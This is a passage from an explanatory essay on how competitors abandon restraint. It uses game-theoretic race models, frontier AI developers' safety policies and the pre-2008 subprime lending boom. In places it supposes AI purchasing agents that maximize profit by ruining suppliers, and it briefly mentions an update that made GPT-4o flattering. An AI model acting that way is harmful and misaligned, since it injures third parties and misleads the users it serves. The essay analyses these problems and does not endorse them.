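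Investors seem to have expected a benefit. *The Value Implications of Mandatory Clawback Provisions* (Bakke, Mahmudi and Virani, 2025) found that when the SEC announced its proposal, companies without clawbacks gained 0.6% relative to what their usual relationship with the market would predict.

Recoveries remain uncommon, and the insurance broker Gallagher saw no notable increase after the rule took effect. The rule may still have worked, since better accounting leaves fewer errors to punish. Companies can also recover money from managers who have left. BP took back more than $40 million from its former chief executive, Bernard Looney, after concluding that he had misled the board about relationships with colleagues, according to Intelligize's *Companies Going Above and Beyond Clawback Requirements*.

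The SEC's rule applies when financial reports are wrong, so it wouldn't cover a manager whose agent had increased profits by ruining suppliers. A company or regulator would have to write a separate clawback for such cases, and regulators can be slow. *Compensation clawbacks* (Borges, 2025) recounts that Congress passed the law in 2010, but the SEC didn't propose its rule until 2015 and didn't adopt it until 2022.

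### When the losses come first

Some losses come before a defector has earned anything. Suppose a maximizing agent has an even chance of failing at launch, which would cost the firm C and leave it with no extra profit. If the launch succeeds, the firm collects five years of gains, worth 859 today, and never pays a penalty. Defection then loses money on average if C is above 859. That threshold is less than a third of the fine needed to deter defection when the fine comes after five years. The managers are still in their jobs when the loss comes, and no law limits its size.

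AI agents often fail early, as all fifteen of Andon Labs' real businesses did. Automated systems can also do a lot of damage quickly, and the penalty can come much later. Knight Capital was fined more than a year after its trading loss.

A firm can greatly reduce early losses by starting with a trial. If a failed launch would cost 1,000, the manufacturer could first let its agent handle 5% of orders, which might reduce the loss to about 50. It could then fix whatever went wrong and try again, much as OpenAI did after an update made GPT-4o flattering. Once a launch has succeeded, the risk of a failed launch no longer gives the firm a reason to stop.

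A trial of a few weeks would reveal that an agent orders the wrong valves, but not that a supplier will go bankrupt two years later. Early losses can therefore keep clumsy agents off the market without stopping those whose harm takes longest to appear.

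## At what point must rivals follow?

Once a defector survives its launch, and before any late penalty arrives, its rivals have to decide whether to copy it. If they keep to the restraint norm, they may lose business, and how much often depends on how many other firms have already defected.

### The tipping point

Suppose the manufacturer belongs to an industry of many similar firms, and a share x of them have defected. Defecting earns a firm an extra a + bx a year and costs it c in expected losses, including fines and lost customers. Its net advantage is

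D = a + bx − c.

Here a is what the first defector would gain, and b is how much larger the gain would be if everyone else had defected. Take a = 2, b = 20 and c = 8, in millions of dollars a year. The first defector loses $6 million a year, so no firm wants to go first. But D rises by $2 million with every tenth of the industry that defects, and it reaches zero when

x = (c − a) / b = 30%.

Beyond this tipping point, a firm does better by defecting than by holding out. A positive b could arise if suppliers recover the defectors' discounts by charging restrained firms more, or if customers move to whichever firm has the loosest terms, as happened with mortgage lenders before 2008.

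Defectors can end up worse off than before even when D is positive. If everyone defects, D is $14 million, which means that a defector earns $14 million more than a firm that holds out alone. Suppose the lone holdout earns $25 million less than it did when everyone kept to the norm, because it now pays the suppliers' highest prices. Each defector then earns $11 million less than it used to, but it would lose another $14 million by going back to the norm alone.

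If b is negative, defectors and restrained firms can coexist. With a = 10, b = −20 and c = 4, the first defector gains $6 million. The gain shrinks as more defectors compete for the same discounts, and it reaches zero when 30% of firms have defected. Below that share more firms defect, and above it some return to restraint, so the industry settles at 30% defectors.

The replicator equation, a standard tool of evolutionary game theory, describes how fast firms switch:

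dx/dt = kx(1 − x)D.

Firms switch by copying others that do better, so change is slow while nearly all firms behave alike. The constant k sets how readily they copy. Using the first set of figures, with k = 0.1 and time measured in years, an industry that starts with 35% defectors has 38% after one year, 51% after three and 90% in less than six. An industry that starts with 25% has fewer than 5% after six and a half years.

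The slow start makes the danger easy to miss but gives an enforcer time to act. Raising c from $8 million to $10 million after one year would move the tipping point to 40%, and defection would die out. After three years, c would have to exceed $12.2 million to stop defection.

In a small market, a single defector can be enough to give rivals a reason to follow. One defector among three firms is 33% of the industry, so the other two would gain by following. In a market of ten firms, four would have to defect before the rest gained by following.

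### When one firm starts a cascade

Real firms differ in how much they have to lose. Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) examines the effect of such differences. In its best-known example, each of 100 people will join a riot once a certain number of others, their threshold, have joined. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, no one would join the first rioter.

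Manufacturers with different values of c also have different thresholds. With a = 2 and b = 20, a firm with c = 8 waits until 30% of the industry has defected, while a firm with c below 2 defects even if no other firm has. A firm's c might be that low because it is close to bankruptcy and has little left for a court to take, or because its managers are about to leave.

If 100 manufacturers had Granovetter's thresholds, an extra expected loss of $200,000 a year for the second most tempted firm would raise its threshold from 1 to 2 and stop the cascade after one defection. A survey of the managers' average willingness to defect would hardly detect the difference. An enforcer with a small budget should therefore concentrate on the firms most tempted to defect. But a second defection for some unrelated reason would restart the cascade.

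Managers also have to guess x, since they can't see what instructions their rivals give to AI agents. If 10% of firms have defected but everyone believes 35% have, firms with a tipping point of 30% will defect, and the mistaken belief will soon be true.

### A race for one prize

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models firms racing to dominate a field of AI. A safe firm takes precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe firm skips them and moves s times as fast, but loses everything with probability p. The first firm to finish takes the prize, and firms that tie share it. Over time, firms tend to copy whichever behaviour earns more.

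If the prize is large and near, income earned along the way hardly matters. Let the prize be worth 100 per unit of time to a safe winner. An unsafe firm with s = 1.5 finishes in two-thirds of the time, so the prize is worth 150 to it, if it survives. With p = 0.6, two competing firms earn on average:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe firm | 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe firm | 0.4 × 150 = 60 | 0.4 × 75 = 30 |

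A firm earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. But when both firms are unsafe, each earns 30 instead of the 50 it would have earned if both had been safe.

The general conditions follow from the same table. Two safe firms do better than two unsafe ones if 1/2 > (1 − p)s/2, which means

p > 1 − 1/s.

For safety to spread, Han and colleagues require a stronger condition, that a safe firm earns more than an unsafe one when half the firms it might meet are unsafe. This means 1/2 + 0 > (1 − p)(s + s/2), or

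p > 1 − 1/(3s).

For s = 1.5, the two limits are 0.33 and 0.78. The paper calls the range between them the dilemma zone, where unsafe behaviour spreads even though it leaves every firm worse off. Below 0.33, firms choose to be unsafe and earn more as a group. Above 0.78, the danger to themselves is enough to make most firms behave safely.

These payoffs also imply a tipping point. If each firm meets a random rival, the net advantage of being unsafe at p = 0.6 is 10 + 20x, which is positive even for the first defector. Other values of p give:

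| Chance of ruin | Two safe firms earn | Two unsafe firms earn | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 each | 60 each | None, the first defector gains |
| 60% | 50 each | 30 each | None, the first defector gains |
| 70% | 50 each | 22.5 each | 18% |
| 78% | 50 each | 16.5 each | About 50% |
| 90% | 50 each | 7.5 each | 82% |

So the dilemma zone contains two situations. Up to a 67% chance of ruin, restraint collapses as soon as one firm is tempted to defect. From 67% to 78%, restraint can survive a few defectors. Even at 90%, an industry where every firm is already unsafe stays unsafe unless more than 18% of firms become safe at about the same time.

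More competitors widen the dilemma zone, because one unsafe firm is enough to deprive all the safe ones of the prize. In the same comparison with five firms in each race, the zone's upper limit rises from 0.78 to 0.94, while its lower limit stays at 0.33.

Matching a rival's last move sustains cooperation in many repeated games, but it doesn't help here because the unsafe firm gains a lead in the first round and keeps it. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, a follow-up by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), looked at safe firms that could slow an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it or refusing to work with it, but would also slow themselves. If they could halt the rival completely, safe behavior spread throughout the dilemma zone, even though the firms that punished it halted too.

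### A distant prize

When the prize is far away, firms care mainly about what they earn each round. In the 2019 paper's example, two firms share a market worth 4 per round, and precautions cost 1, so two safe firms earn 1 each. An unsafe firm that is 1.5 times as fast as its safe rival gets 60% of the market, or 2.4. The safe firm gets 1.6, which leaves it 0.6 after precautions. Two unsafe firms earn 2 each. The unsafe firms' earnings again have to be multiplied by 1 − p.

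The safe firm now loses part of the market instead of the whole prize. If nobody ever detects unsafe behaviour, the two limits are 0.50 and 0.64, so the dilemma zone is much narrower than before. If an unsafe firm has an even chance each round of being caught and earning nothing for that round, safety spreads at every value of p, which removes the dilemma zone. Matching also becomes useful, because a firm that copies its rival's last move is at a disadvantage for only one round.

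The dilemma can also reverse. With the same 50% chance of detection and p below 0.33, firms choose safety even though two unsafe firms would earn more than two safe ones. Han and colleagues conclude that risk-taking may then need encouragement. But they measure welfare by the competing firms' average payoff, so counting harm to anyone else could overturn their conclusion.

### Would rivals slow down?

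Later models let firms choose their speed, so they can be used to study how rivals respond when one firm slows down. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models developers that divide their resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. In this model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has negative value for them.

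An invented example shows how this can be rational. Five firms are racing. AGI would bring the winner $100 billion if it goes well, but there is a 30% chance of a catastrophe that costs every firm $400 billion. Reaching AGI is therefore worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 400 = −$50 billion to the winner. A firm expects to lose $120 billion if it drops out while the others continue, but $106 billion if it stays in with a one-in-five chance of winning. Dziuda says in an interview with UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would affect the firm anyway, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

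This assumes that one firm's exit doesn't make the race safer. If leaving reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than about 3.5 percentage points, the firm would do better to leave. A firm is more likely to have that much influence when it has few competitors.

A costlier catastrophe wouldn't change the firm's decision. If it cost $800 billion, the firm would expect to lose $240 billion by leaving and $226 billion by staying, still a difference of $14 billion. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that greater risk even widens the range of conditions under which competitors deploy too early.

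In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that enough danger can stop a race. In their model, two firms can change speed, pause or resume at any time. Safety research advances at a steady speed g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own progress and falls at the smaller rate β with its rival's.

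If both firms race, their profits grow at the rate α − β. If both keep pace with safety research, their profits grow at only g times that rate, so they give up (1 − g)(α − β). A leader whose rival never slows gives up more by slowing down, namely (1 − g)α. The outcome depends on how the hazard, the rate at which disasters occur once the firms get ahead of safety, compares with these two quantities. For α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the model gives:

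| Hazard | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing or keeping pace with safety |
| Above 1 | Keeping pace with safety |

In the middle range, each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a hazard of 0.9 in which the leader can wait for its rival to catch up. If the leader expects the rival to keep racing regardless, it races too, because waiting is worth 0.3396 per unit of its current profit and racing at once is worth 0.3448. If it expects the rival to slow down after catching up, it waits. A leader does better to slow down even against a rival that never does only when the hazard is above the range's upper limit.

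Secrecy weakens this cooperation. If a firm's progress becomes visible only when it deploys a model, the firm can race in private and build a lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives the longest delay in response that cooperation can survive. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the discount rate of 3 from their example, that delay is about 0.61 units of time. In that time, a racing firm could more than triple its profit if its rival stood still.

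*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much one firm's restraint achieves. In its model, three AI developers each decide how much of their computing power to use for making models more capable. Arriving early improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of them would ruin all three.

| | Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe |
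|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | – | 50% | 75% |
| One slows down | 0.06% | 35% | 57% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 0.06% | 6% |

The rivals slow down, but only part of the way, and the lone developer achieves 27% of what the common rule would. A smaller slowdown may have the opposite effect. In Gan's model, when one developer slows down slightly, its two rivals speed up if the prize is worth less than three times what each developer would have without winning.

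In this model, a racing developer accepts another month's delay only if the delay removes 33 times as much danger as it would have to under a common rule. Most of the difference comes from competition for the prize, and the difference grows with more competitors. Developers spend 11% of their computing power on capability research when there are two of them, 50% with three and 95% with four.

The figures are illustrative. Gan took the 75% chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the advantage of arriving early so that three developers would choose 50%. With a 25% chance instead, the ratio falls from 33 to 6.9. The common rule still does much better than racing, reducing the chance of catastrophe to about 4%.

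### From building AI to using it

These models all describe races to develop AI, so applying them to the manufacturer takes further assumptions, including one about the prize. A purchasing agent earns money every month, and a carmaker that buys valves from a defector this year can buy from someone else when the contract ends. Han's distant prize is therefore the better comparison, unless the defector's gains compound into a lead that rivals can never close. When the prize is distant, detection matters more and a single early defection is less decisive.

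The models also assume that recklessness endangers the competitors themselves. Fudenberg and Koh's firms slow down because a disaster would end their own profits. But a purchasing agent that bankrupts a small supplier may cost the manufacturer little and its rivals nothing. If the manufacturer's own chance of ruin is 5%, the case falls far below the dilemma zone in Han's near-prize model, where defection counts as good for everyone because the model leaves out the supplier. The models of shared catastrophe become relevant if many companies depend on the same supplier, or if the agent could cause very large-scale damage.

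Another assumption is that removing the stopping point from an agent's goal takes business from rivals. If the manufacturer keeps its extra savings as profit, a restrained competitor sells as many valves as before and can keep following the norm. If the manufacturer uses the savings to cut prices, competitors that don't follow lose customers. The nearest thing to a measurement of how the gain depends on others comes from German petrol stations, where a lone adopter of pricing software earned no extra margin, but two competing adopters did.

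Finally, rivals have to know what they are responding to. AI developers eventually release their models, and outsiders can test them, whereas a manufacturer may never reveal its agent's instructions. A secret defector avoids retaliation, which makes cooperation harder to sustain, but rivals also have less reason to copy a strategy they can't identify.

### What developers say about careless rivals

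AI developers have published policies on how they would respond if competitors took fewer precautions. These policies usually set thresholds for dangerous abilities and the safeguards a model must have once it reaches them. Anthropic's first version, in September 2023, committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The commitment applied whatever other developers did.

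OpenAI took a different approach when it updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause. OpenAI has since published a separate document on its legal obligations, but it still bases its management of the most serious risks on the Preparedness Framework.

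Google DeepMind's latest *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) warns that some safeguards do society much less good unless the whole industry adopts them. When the company decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider what is already available elsewhere. It reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards.

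That reasoning can be correct for each release and still lower the tipping point. Suppose c, the expected cost of defecting, falls from 8 to 3 as the share of careless developers rises from zero to 100%, because each release seems to add less harm than the one before. With a = 2 and b = 20, the tipping point drops from 30% to 24%. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective works against this. If all developers but one kept such a promise, they couldn't drag down each other's standards, but the remaining developer could still drag down theirs.

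Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that one executive had told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force from July argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry.

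It also includes commitments that depend on rivals. If Anthropic has a model that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model similarly waits for its rival to catch up. If all competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, delaying development if necessary.

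Neither commitment covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in that case, but it doesn't promise to. This gap may matter a great deal, because the top model changes so often that a clear lead is hard to establish.

The policy states that Anthropic worried about careful developers pausing while others raced on, but that this had not yet happened. Anthropic therefore changed its promise because of what it expected rivals to do. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders considered the change a broken commitment, and some asked why any other company should make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't.

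### Which kinds of restraint have spread?

Competitors copied the practice of publishing a safety policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Meta, Amazon and xAI among the developers that have one. GovAI adds that these policies served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. So a restraint that began as one company's choice became, in part, a legal duty for its rivals. But publishing a policy is a small burden compared with delaying a model, and the company that had promised to pause dropped that promise, which could have been the most burdensome commitment.

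Other cheap precautions have spread quickly, such as Anthropic's search of its own records after the Hugging Face breach. Restraint that reduces revenue has spread less readily. When Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours, though it said the agreement contained similar limits.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon expressed support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for such a slowdown. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect established companies' profits.

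Later that month, the chipmaker Nvidia and the AI developers Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to set up internal safety controls, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee that oversees the results. The accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed.

Gan argues that such an accord can reduce risk without slowing the race. In the model, if outside audits led all three developers to use 25% of their computing power for safety instead of 5%, the developers would also raise the share for capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. With the same share for safety and a common limit on capability research, it would fall to 4%.

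## Why did risky lending pay before 2008, and for whom?

American mortgage lenders raced in this way in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. Some began lending to people who were unlikely to repay and took business from more careful competitors, many of whom then did the same. Most of the boldest lenders later failed. The records are unusually good because Congress set up a Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that could question executives under oath and read their emails.

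The comparison with maximizing agents is loose, because careful lenders also wanted to maximize profit but limited whom they would lend to and on what terms. A defector in this market was a lender that dropped those limits to make more loans.

### Loans, slices and borrowed money

A subprime mortgage is a home loan to someone with a relatively poor credit history. A lender that keeps such a loan for 30 years loses money if the borrower stops paying, so it has reason to check the borrower's income. By the 2000s most lenders sold their loans instead. In a process called securitization, a bank would pool thousands of loans and sell investors the right to the borrowers' payments.

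The bank divided these rights into slices. Investors in the safest slice were paid first, and the riskiest slice took the first losses. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Securitization and the Mortgage Crisis* (2010) gives an example in which the pool loses 4% of its value. The last column below extends the example to a 10% loss.

| Slice | Share of the pool | Loss if the pool loses 4% | Loss if the pool loses 10% |
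|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 92% | None | 2% |
| AA | 3% | None | 100% |
| BBB | 4% | 75% | 100% |
| Unrated | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Many of the banks that held the safest slices had bought them with borrowed money, so even a 2% loss could do serious damage. Suppose a bank has $1 billion of its own, borrows $29 billion and buys $30 billion of mortgage securities, giving it leverage of 30 to 1. If the securities earn 1% more than the bank's costs, it makes $300 million a year, a 30% return for its owners. If the securities lose 3.3% of their value, the owners lose their entire $1 billion.

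The owners can still make a profit. Suppose they take out the $300 million every year for four years, and the securities then fall by 10%, or $3 billion. The owners have received $1.2 billion and lost $1 billion. The people who lent to the bank lose the other $2 billion, unless a government rescues them.

A rule change by the SEC in 2004 may have added to this leverage, but how much is disputed, and it can't have been the only cause. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that leverage at the five largest American investment banks rose after 2004 but had been higher still in the late 1990s. The rule let the banks' trading subsidiaries use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed, and in return the SEC began supervising the parent companies. Many accounts of the crisis say this let the banks go from 12-to-1 leverage to 30-to-1 or more, but the 30-to-1 ratios were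 those of the parents, and the subsidiaries had not been subject to a 12-to-1 limit before.

### Why the loans looked safe

Subprime loans made up 8.3% of new US mortgages in 2003, 20.9% in 2004 and 22.7% in 2005, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Subprime Lending*. In 2006 they reached 23.5%, or $600 billion. These shares somewhat exaggerate the growth, because refinancing by people with good credit hit a record in 2003 and then fell. The number of subprime loans rose by about 70% between 2003 and 2005, while their share almost tripled.

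Lenders also loosened the terms. They accepted smaller down payments, stopped asking for proof of income, and offered low "teaser" rates that rose sharply after two or three years. Interest-only loans rose from 2% of new mortgages in 2004 to 20% in 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The Mortgage Crisis* (2010).

Few of these loans went bad at first, because house prices were rising. A borrower who couldn't afford the payments could sell the house at a profit or take out a new loan against its higher value. After adjusting for house prices and differences between borrowers, the economists Demyanyk and Van Hemert found that the quality of subprime loans had fallen for six years in a row before the crisis, and that rising house prices had hidden the decline between 2003 and 2005.

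The lending helped push house prices up. Each lender's loans looked safe partly because other lenders were still willing to refinance them, so a lender's expected losses fell as more competitors joined in. When prices began to fall after April 2006 and lenders began to withdraw, borrowers who needed a new loan couldn't get one, and the losses reached nearly all the lenders within about two years.

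Lenders had already had a warning in 1998, when a financial crisis in Russia made investors avoid risky assets. Most of the largest subprime lenders went bankrupt, closed or were sold over the next two years. Defection was self-limiting in that it removed these firms, but subprime lending continued. Larger companies bought the survivors. Citigroup acquired one, HSBC another, and parts of a third became the lender Ameriquest and the subprime arm of Washington Mutual (WaMu), a large savings bank.

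### How rivals were drawn in

Ameriquest rose from eleventh to first among subprime lenders by processing loans on something like an assembly line and undercutting its competitors. Angelo Mozilo, the chief executive of Countrywide, told investors that Ameriquest was "clearly the aggressor", according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Expansion*. But Mozilo also wanted Countrywide, which became the largest US mortgage lender in 2004, to make about 30% of the country's home loans.

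Countrywide's policy was to match any loan a competitor offered. Its chief risk officer, John McMurray, warned in February 2007 that it might look as if the company had "ceded our risk standards" to its most lenient rival, as the National Whistleblower Center recounts. Matching can make a lender riskier than any competitor it copies. If one rival accepts tiny down payments, another doesn't check incomes and a third lends to speculators, a lender that matches them all ends up with all three kinds of bad loan.

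Executives often knew the loans were risky. Angelo Mozilo, Countrywide's chief executive, had warned senior managers that option ARMs could bring "financial and reputational catastrophe". These adjustable-rate mortgages let borrowers pay less than the interest they owed, so that their debt grew. Countrywide continued to make these loans and held many of them on its own books.

Richard Bowen, a banker at Citigroup, recalled a decision there to "hold our nose" and buy loans made without proof of income "if we want to stay in business". The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The Mortgage Machine* also quotes Patricia Lindsay, a former fraud specialist at the lender New Century, who said that a good loan used to be "one that pays" and became "one that could be sold". Saleability was a proxy for repayment, and lenders pursued it until the loans they could sell were no longer reliably repaid.

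Wall Street's investment banks worried that the big commercial banks would learn to package loans without them, so they bought mortgage lenders to secure a supply of loans. Lehman Brothers bought six and Bear Stearns three. Merrill Lynch was among the last to buy. American Banker's *Leading Subprime Originators* (2006) noted that Merrill was buying First Franklin, one of the ten largest subprime lenders. House prices peaked that year, and Merrill closed First Franklin to new borrowers in 2008.

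In July 2007, with subprime lenders already failing, Citigroup's chief executive, Charles Prince, told the Financial Times that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance". Prince, who lost his job that November, was talking about loans for corporate takeovers, though people often quote the remark as a comment on subprime mortgages. It still describes the pressure well, because a bank that stopped making risky loans early would report lower profits than its competitors every quarter until the market fell, and nobody knew when that would be.

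Regulators also competed for banks. American banks could choose a state or national charter, and each came with a different supervisor, funded by fees from the banks it supervised. When states tried to ban abusive loans, the regulator of national banks ruled that most such laws did not apply to those banks, which made defection easier just as it was spreading. The regulator's head had called this immunity "a significant benefit" of a national charter. Three large banks then switched to national charters, which raised the regulator's budget.

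### Did competition lower standards?

Executives have a reason to blame their competitors, so their recollections are weak evidence that rivalry caused the decline in lending standards. Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven (2008), in *Credit Booms and Lending Standards*, tested this with the application records that most US lenders have to file. They compared rejection rates across metropolitan areas, adjusting for incomes and local economic conditions because a lower rate might only mean that applicants had become more creditworthy.

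Standards fell more where lending had grown faster and where lenders sold more of their loans to be securitized. They also fell when large new lenders entered an area, as one would expect if established lenders loosened their terms to keep customers. In the 2009 version, Dell'Ariccia and colleagues still found this effect of new entrants after controlling for house prices and securitization.

The version that Dell'Ariccia and colleagues published in 2012 instead linked the decline in lending standards to demand. In areas where applications were growing quickly, lenders rejected fewer people and paid less attention to the size of a loan relative to the borrower's income. New lenders probably went to the places where demand was booming, so the effects of competition and demand are hard to separate. The research supports the view that competition contributed, but it doesn't show how many lenders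 had to loosen their standards before the rest followed, so it can't locate a tipping point.

### What happened to the biggest lenders

American Banker's *Top Subprime Lenders* (2007) ranked the largest subprime lenders of 2006. The last column adds what became of them.

| Lender | Subprime loans in 2006 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| HSBC Finance | $52.6bn | HSBC ended its US subprime lending by 2009 |
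| New Century | $51.6bn | Bankrupt in 2007 |
| Countrywide | $40.6bn | Sold to Bank of America in 2008 |
| WMC | $33.2bn | General Electric closed it in 2007 |
| Fremont | $31.8bn | Left the market in 2007, parent bankrupt in 2008 |
| Option One | $29.8bn | H&R Block ended its lending in 2007 |
| Wells Fargo | $27.9bn | Survived |
| First Franklin | $27.7bn | Merrill Lynch closed it in 2008 |

Selling the loans did not fully protect a lender. New Century, for example, had promised to buy back any loan that went bad within the first few months. Once house prices stopped rising, many borrowers defaulted almost immediately, and New Century had to buy back loans it could no longer afford. Its managers had been told that borrowers who took a second loan to cover their down payment were four times as likely as others to fall seriously behind, but the company then made more of these loans.

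The banks that bought such loans had warnings too. They paid a company called Clayton to check samples of them. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Graphics*, Clayton rejected 28% of the loans it reviewed between January 2006 and June 2007, but the banks accepted 39% of the rejected loans anyway. Those were about one in nine of all the loans Clayton reviewed.

### Lenders that held back

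Wells Fargo refused to offer option ARMs, although WaMu called them its most profitable mortgage. "We did lose revenue, and we did lose volume," Wells Fargo's chief executive, John Stumpf, told the commission. The bank lost first place among US mortgage lenders to Countrywide in 2004, though option ARMs may not have been the only reason. It recovered after the crisis and in 2012 made nearly 30% of new US mortgages, about the share that Mozilo had wanted for Countrywide.

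Wells Fargo's restraint was only partial, since it was also the seventh-largest subprime lender in 2006. It could turn down one profitable product because it had many others. New Century did little except make risky loans and sell them, so it couldn't have stopped without replacing nearly all of its business.

The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) is a clearer example of a lender's rival losing business and then regaining it. This government agency insures loans to people with modest incomes or weak credit, many of whom could also get a subprime loan. It kept its requirements while private lenders dropped theirs. The FHA and a similar programme for military veterans together backed nearly 20% of new mortgages in 1994, but only about 3% in 2006. Their share was more than 20% in 2008, after the private lenders had collapsed.

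Restraint eventually paid off, but only for lenders that could survive until then. The FHA lost five-sixths of its market share, but it had government backing and no shareholders to object. A private company with the same record would probably have gone bankrupt, replaced its managers or changed its policy before 2007.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that bought most ordinary mortgages, had standards that excluded many of the new loans. The kind of loan they mostly bought fell from over 60% of new mortgages in 2003 to 35% in 2006. They responded by buying riskier loans and investing in securities backed by subprime loans they could not have bought directly. In one deal, Fannie Mae bought an entire $155 million slice of securities backed by New Century's mortgages. The government took control of both companies in September 2008.

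Golden West, a Californian savings bank, tried to sell option ARMs, a risky kind of mortgage, safely. It had sold them since the 1980s, kept them on its own books and tested how they would perform if house prices fell. Its losses were among the lowest in the industry until its owners sold it to the bank Wachovia in 2006. Two years later its loans were defaulting in large numbers, and Wachovia had to be rescued by a merger with Wells Fargo, which had refused to write option ARMs. Golden West was more careful than most lenders because it bore its own losses, but it was not careful enough to withstand a nationwide fall in house prices.

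JPMorgan Chase, which had reduced its subprime holdings before the crash, was strong enough in 2008 to buy Bear Stearns and WaMu's banking business. In 2013 it agreed to pay $13 billion to settle claims over mortgage securities. Bear Stearns and WaMu had sold many of those securities before the purchases, so a large part of the penalty for their conduct fell on the shareholders of a more cautious bank.

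### Did the executives lose?

The five highest-ranking executives at Bear Stearns and their counterparts at Lehman Brothers came out ahead between 2000 and 2008, despite their losses when the firms collapsed. *The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) reports that the Bear Stearns team took out about $1.4 billion in cash bonuses and share sales over that period, and the Lehman team about $1 billion. Each team took out more than its shares had been worth in 2000, and nobody clawed back the bonuses when the firms collapsed. Many people had assumed that the top managers of the failed banks were wiped out, because they owned a lot of stock. If that were true, the prospect of ruin had not deterred even people who would bear it personally.

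Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2009) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*. They studied the chief executives of nearly a hundred banks and found that they did not sell their shares ahead of the crisis and lost very large sums as a result. Banks whose chief executives had incentives closer to those of shareholders did no better in the crisis, and perhaps did worse. Large cash bonuses and stock options did not predict worse results either.

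The findings are compatible because the studies measure gains and losses from different dates. Suppose an executive owns $50 million of shares in 2000, takes out $150 million over the next few years, and still holds $200 million of shares when the market peaks. If the bank then fails, the executive has lost $200 million since the peak but gained $100 million since 2000. The two studies also cover different people, since most banks in the larger sample did not collapse as Bear Stearns and Lehman did.

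The remaining disagreement is about motive. Bank chiefs who knew a crash was coming should have sold more of their shares, so Fahlenbrach and Stulz's result suggests that most of them believed in what they were doing. Bebchuk and colleagues don't need to assume that anyone foresaw the crash, because an executive who has already cashed out a fortune can afford to take a larger risk with the rest, even while hoping to keep it. Bhagat and Bolton (2011) studied the chief executives of 14 large US financial companies and reached a conclusion closer to that of Bebchuk and colleagues, because these executives had sold far more stock than they bought.

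Mozilo had less left to lose than most because he had already sold so many Countrywide shares. The New York Times reported that he had made $406 million from these sales since 1984, including $129 million in the year before August 2007. In 2010 he settled the SEC's fraud charges for $67.5 million without admitting wrongdoing, and Countrywide's new owner paid part of it. The settlement was about a sixth of what he had made from the shares and came more than three years after his most profitable sales, a delay that raises the break-even penalty.

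Paying managers more like shareholders would not have solved this. In the 30-to-1 example, the lenders bore most of the loss, so the gamble was worth taking for the bank's owners. A manager whose interests matched the owners' perfectly would have taken it too.

### Rescues and bystanders

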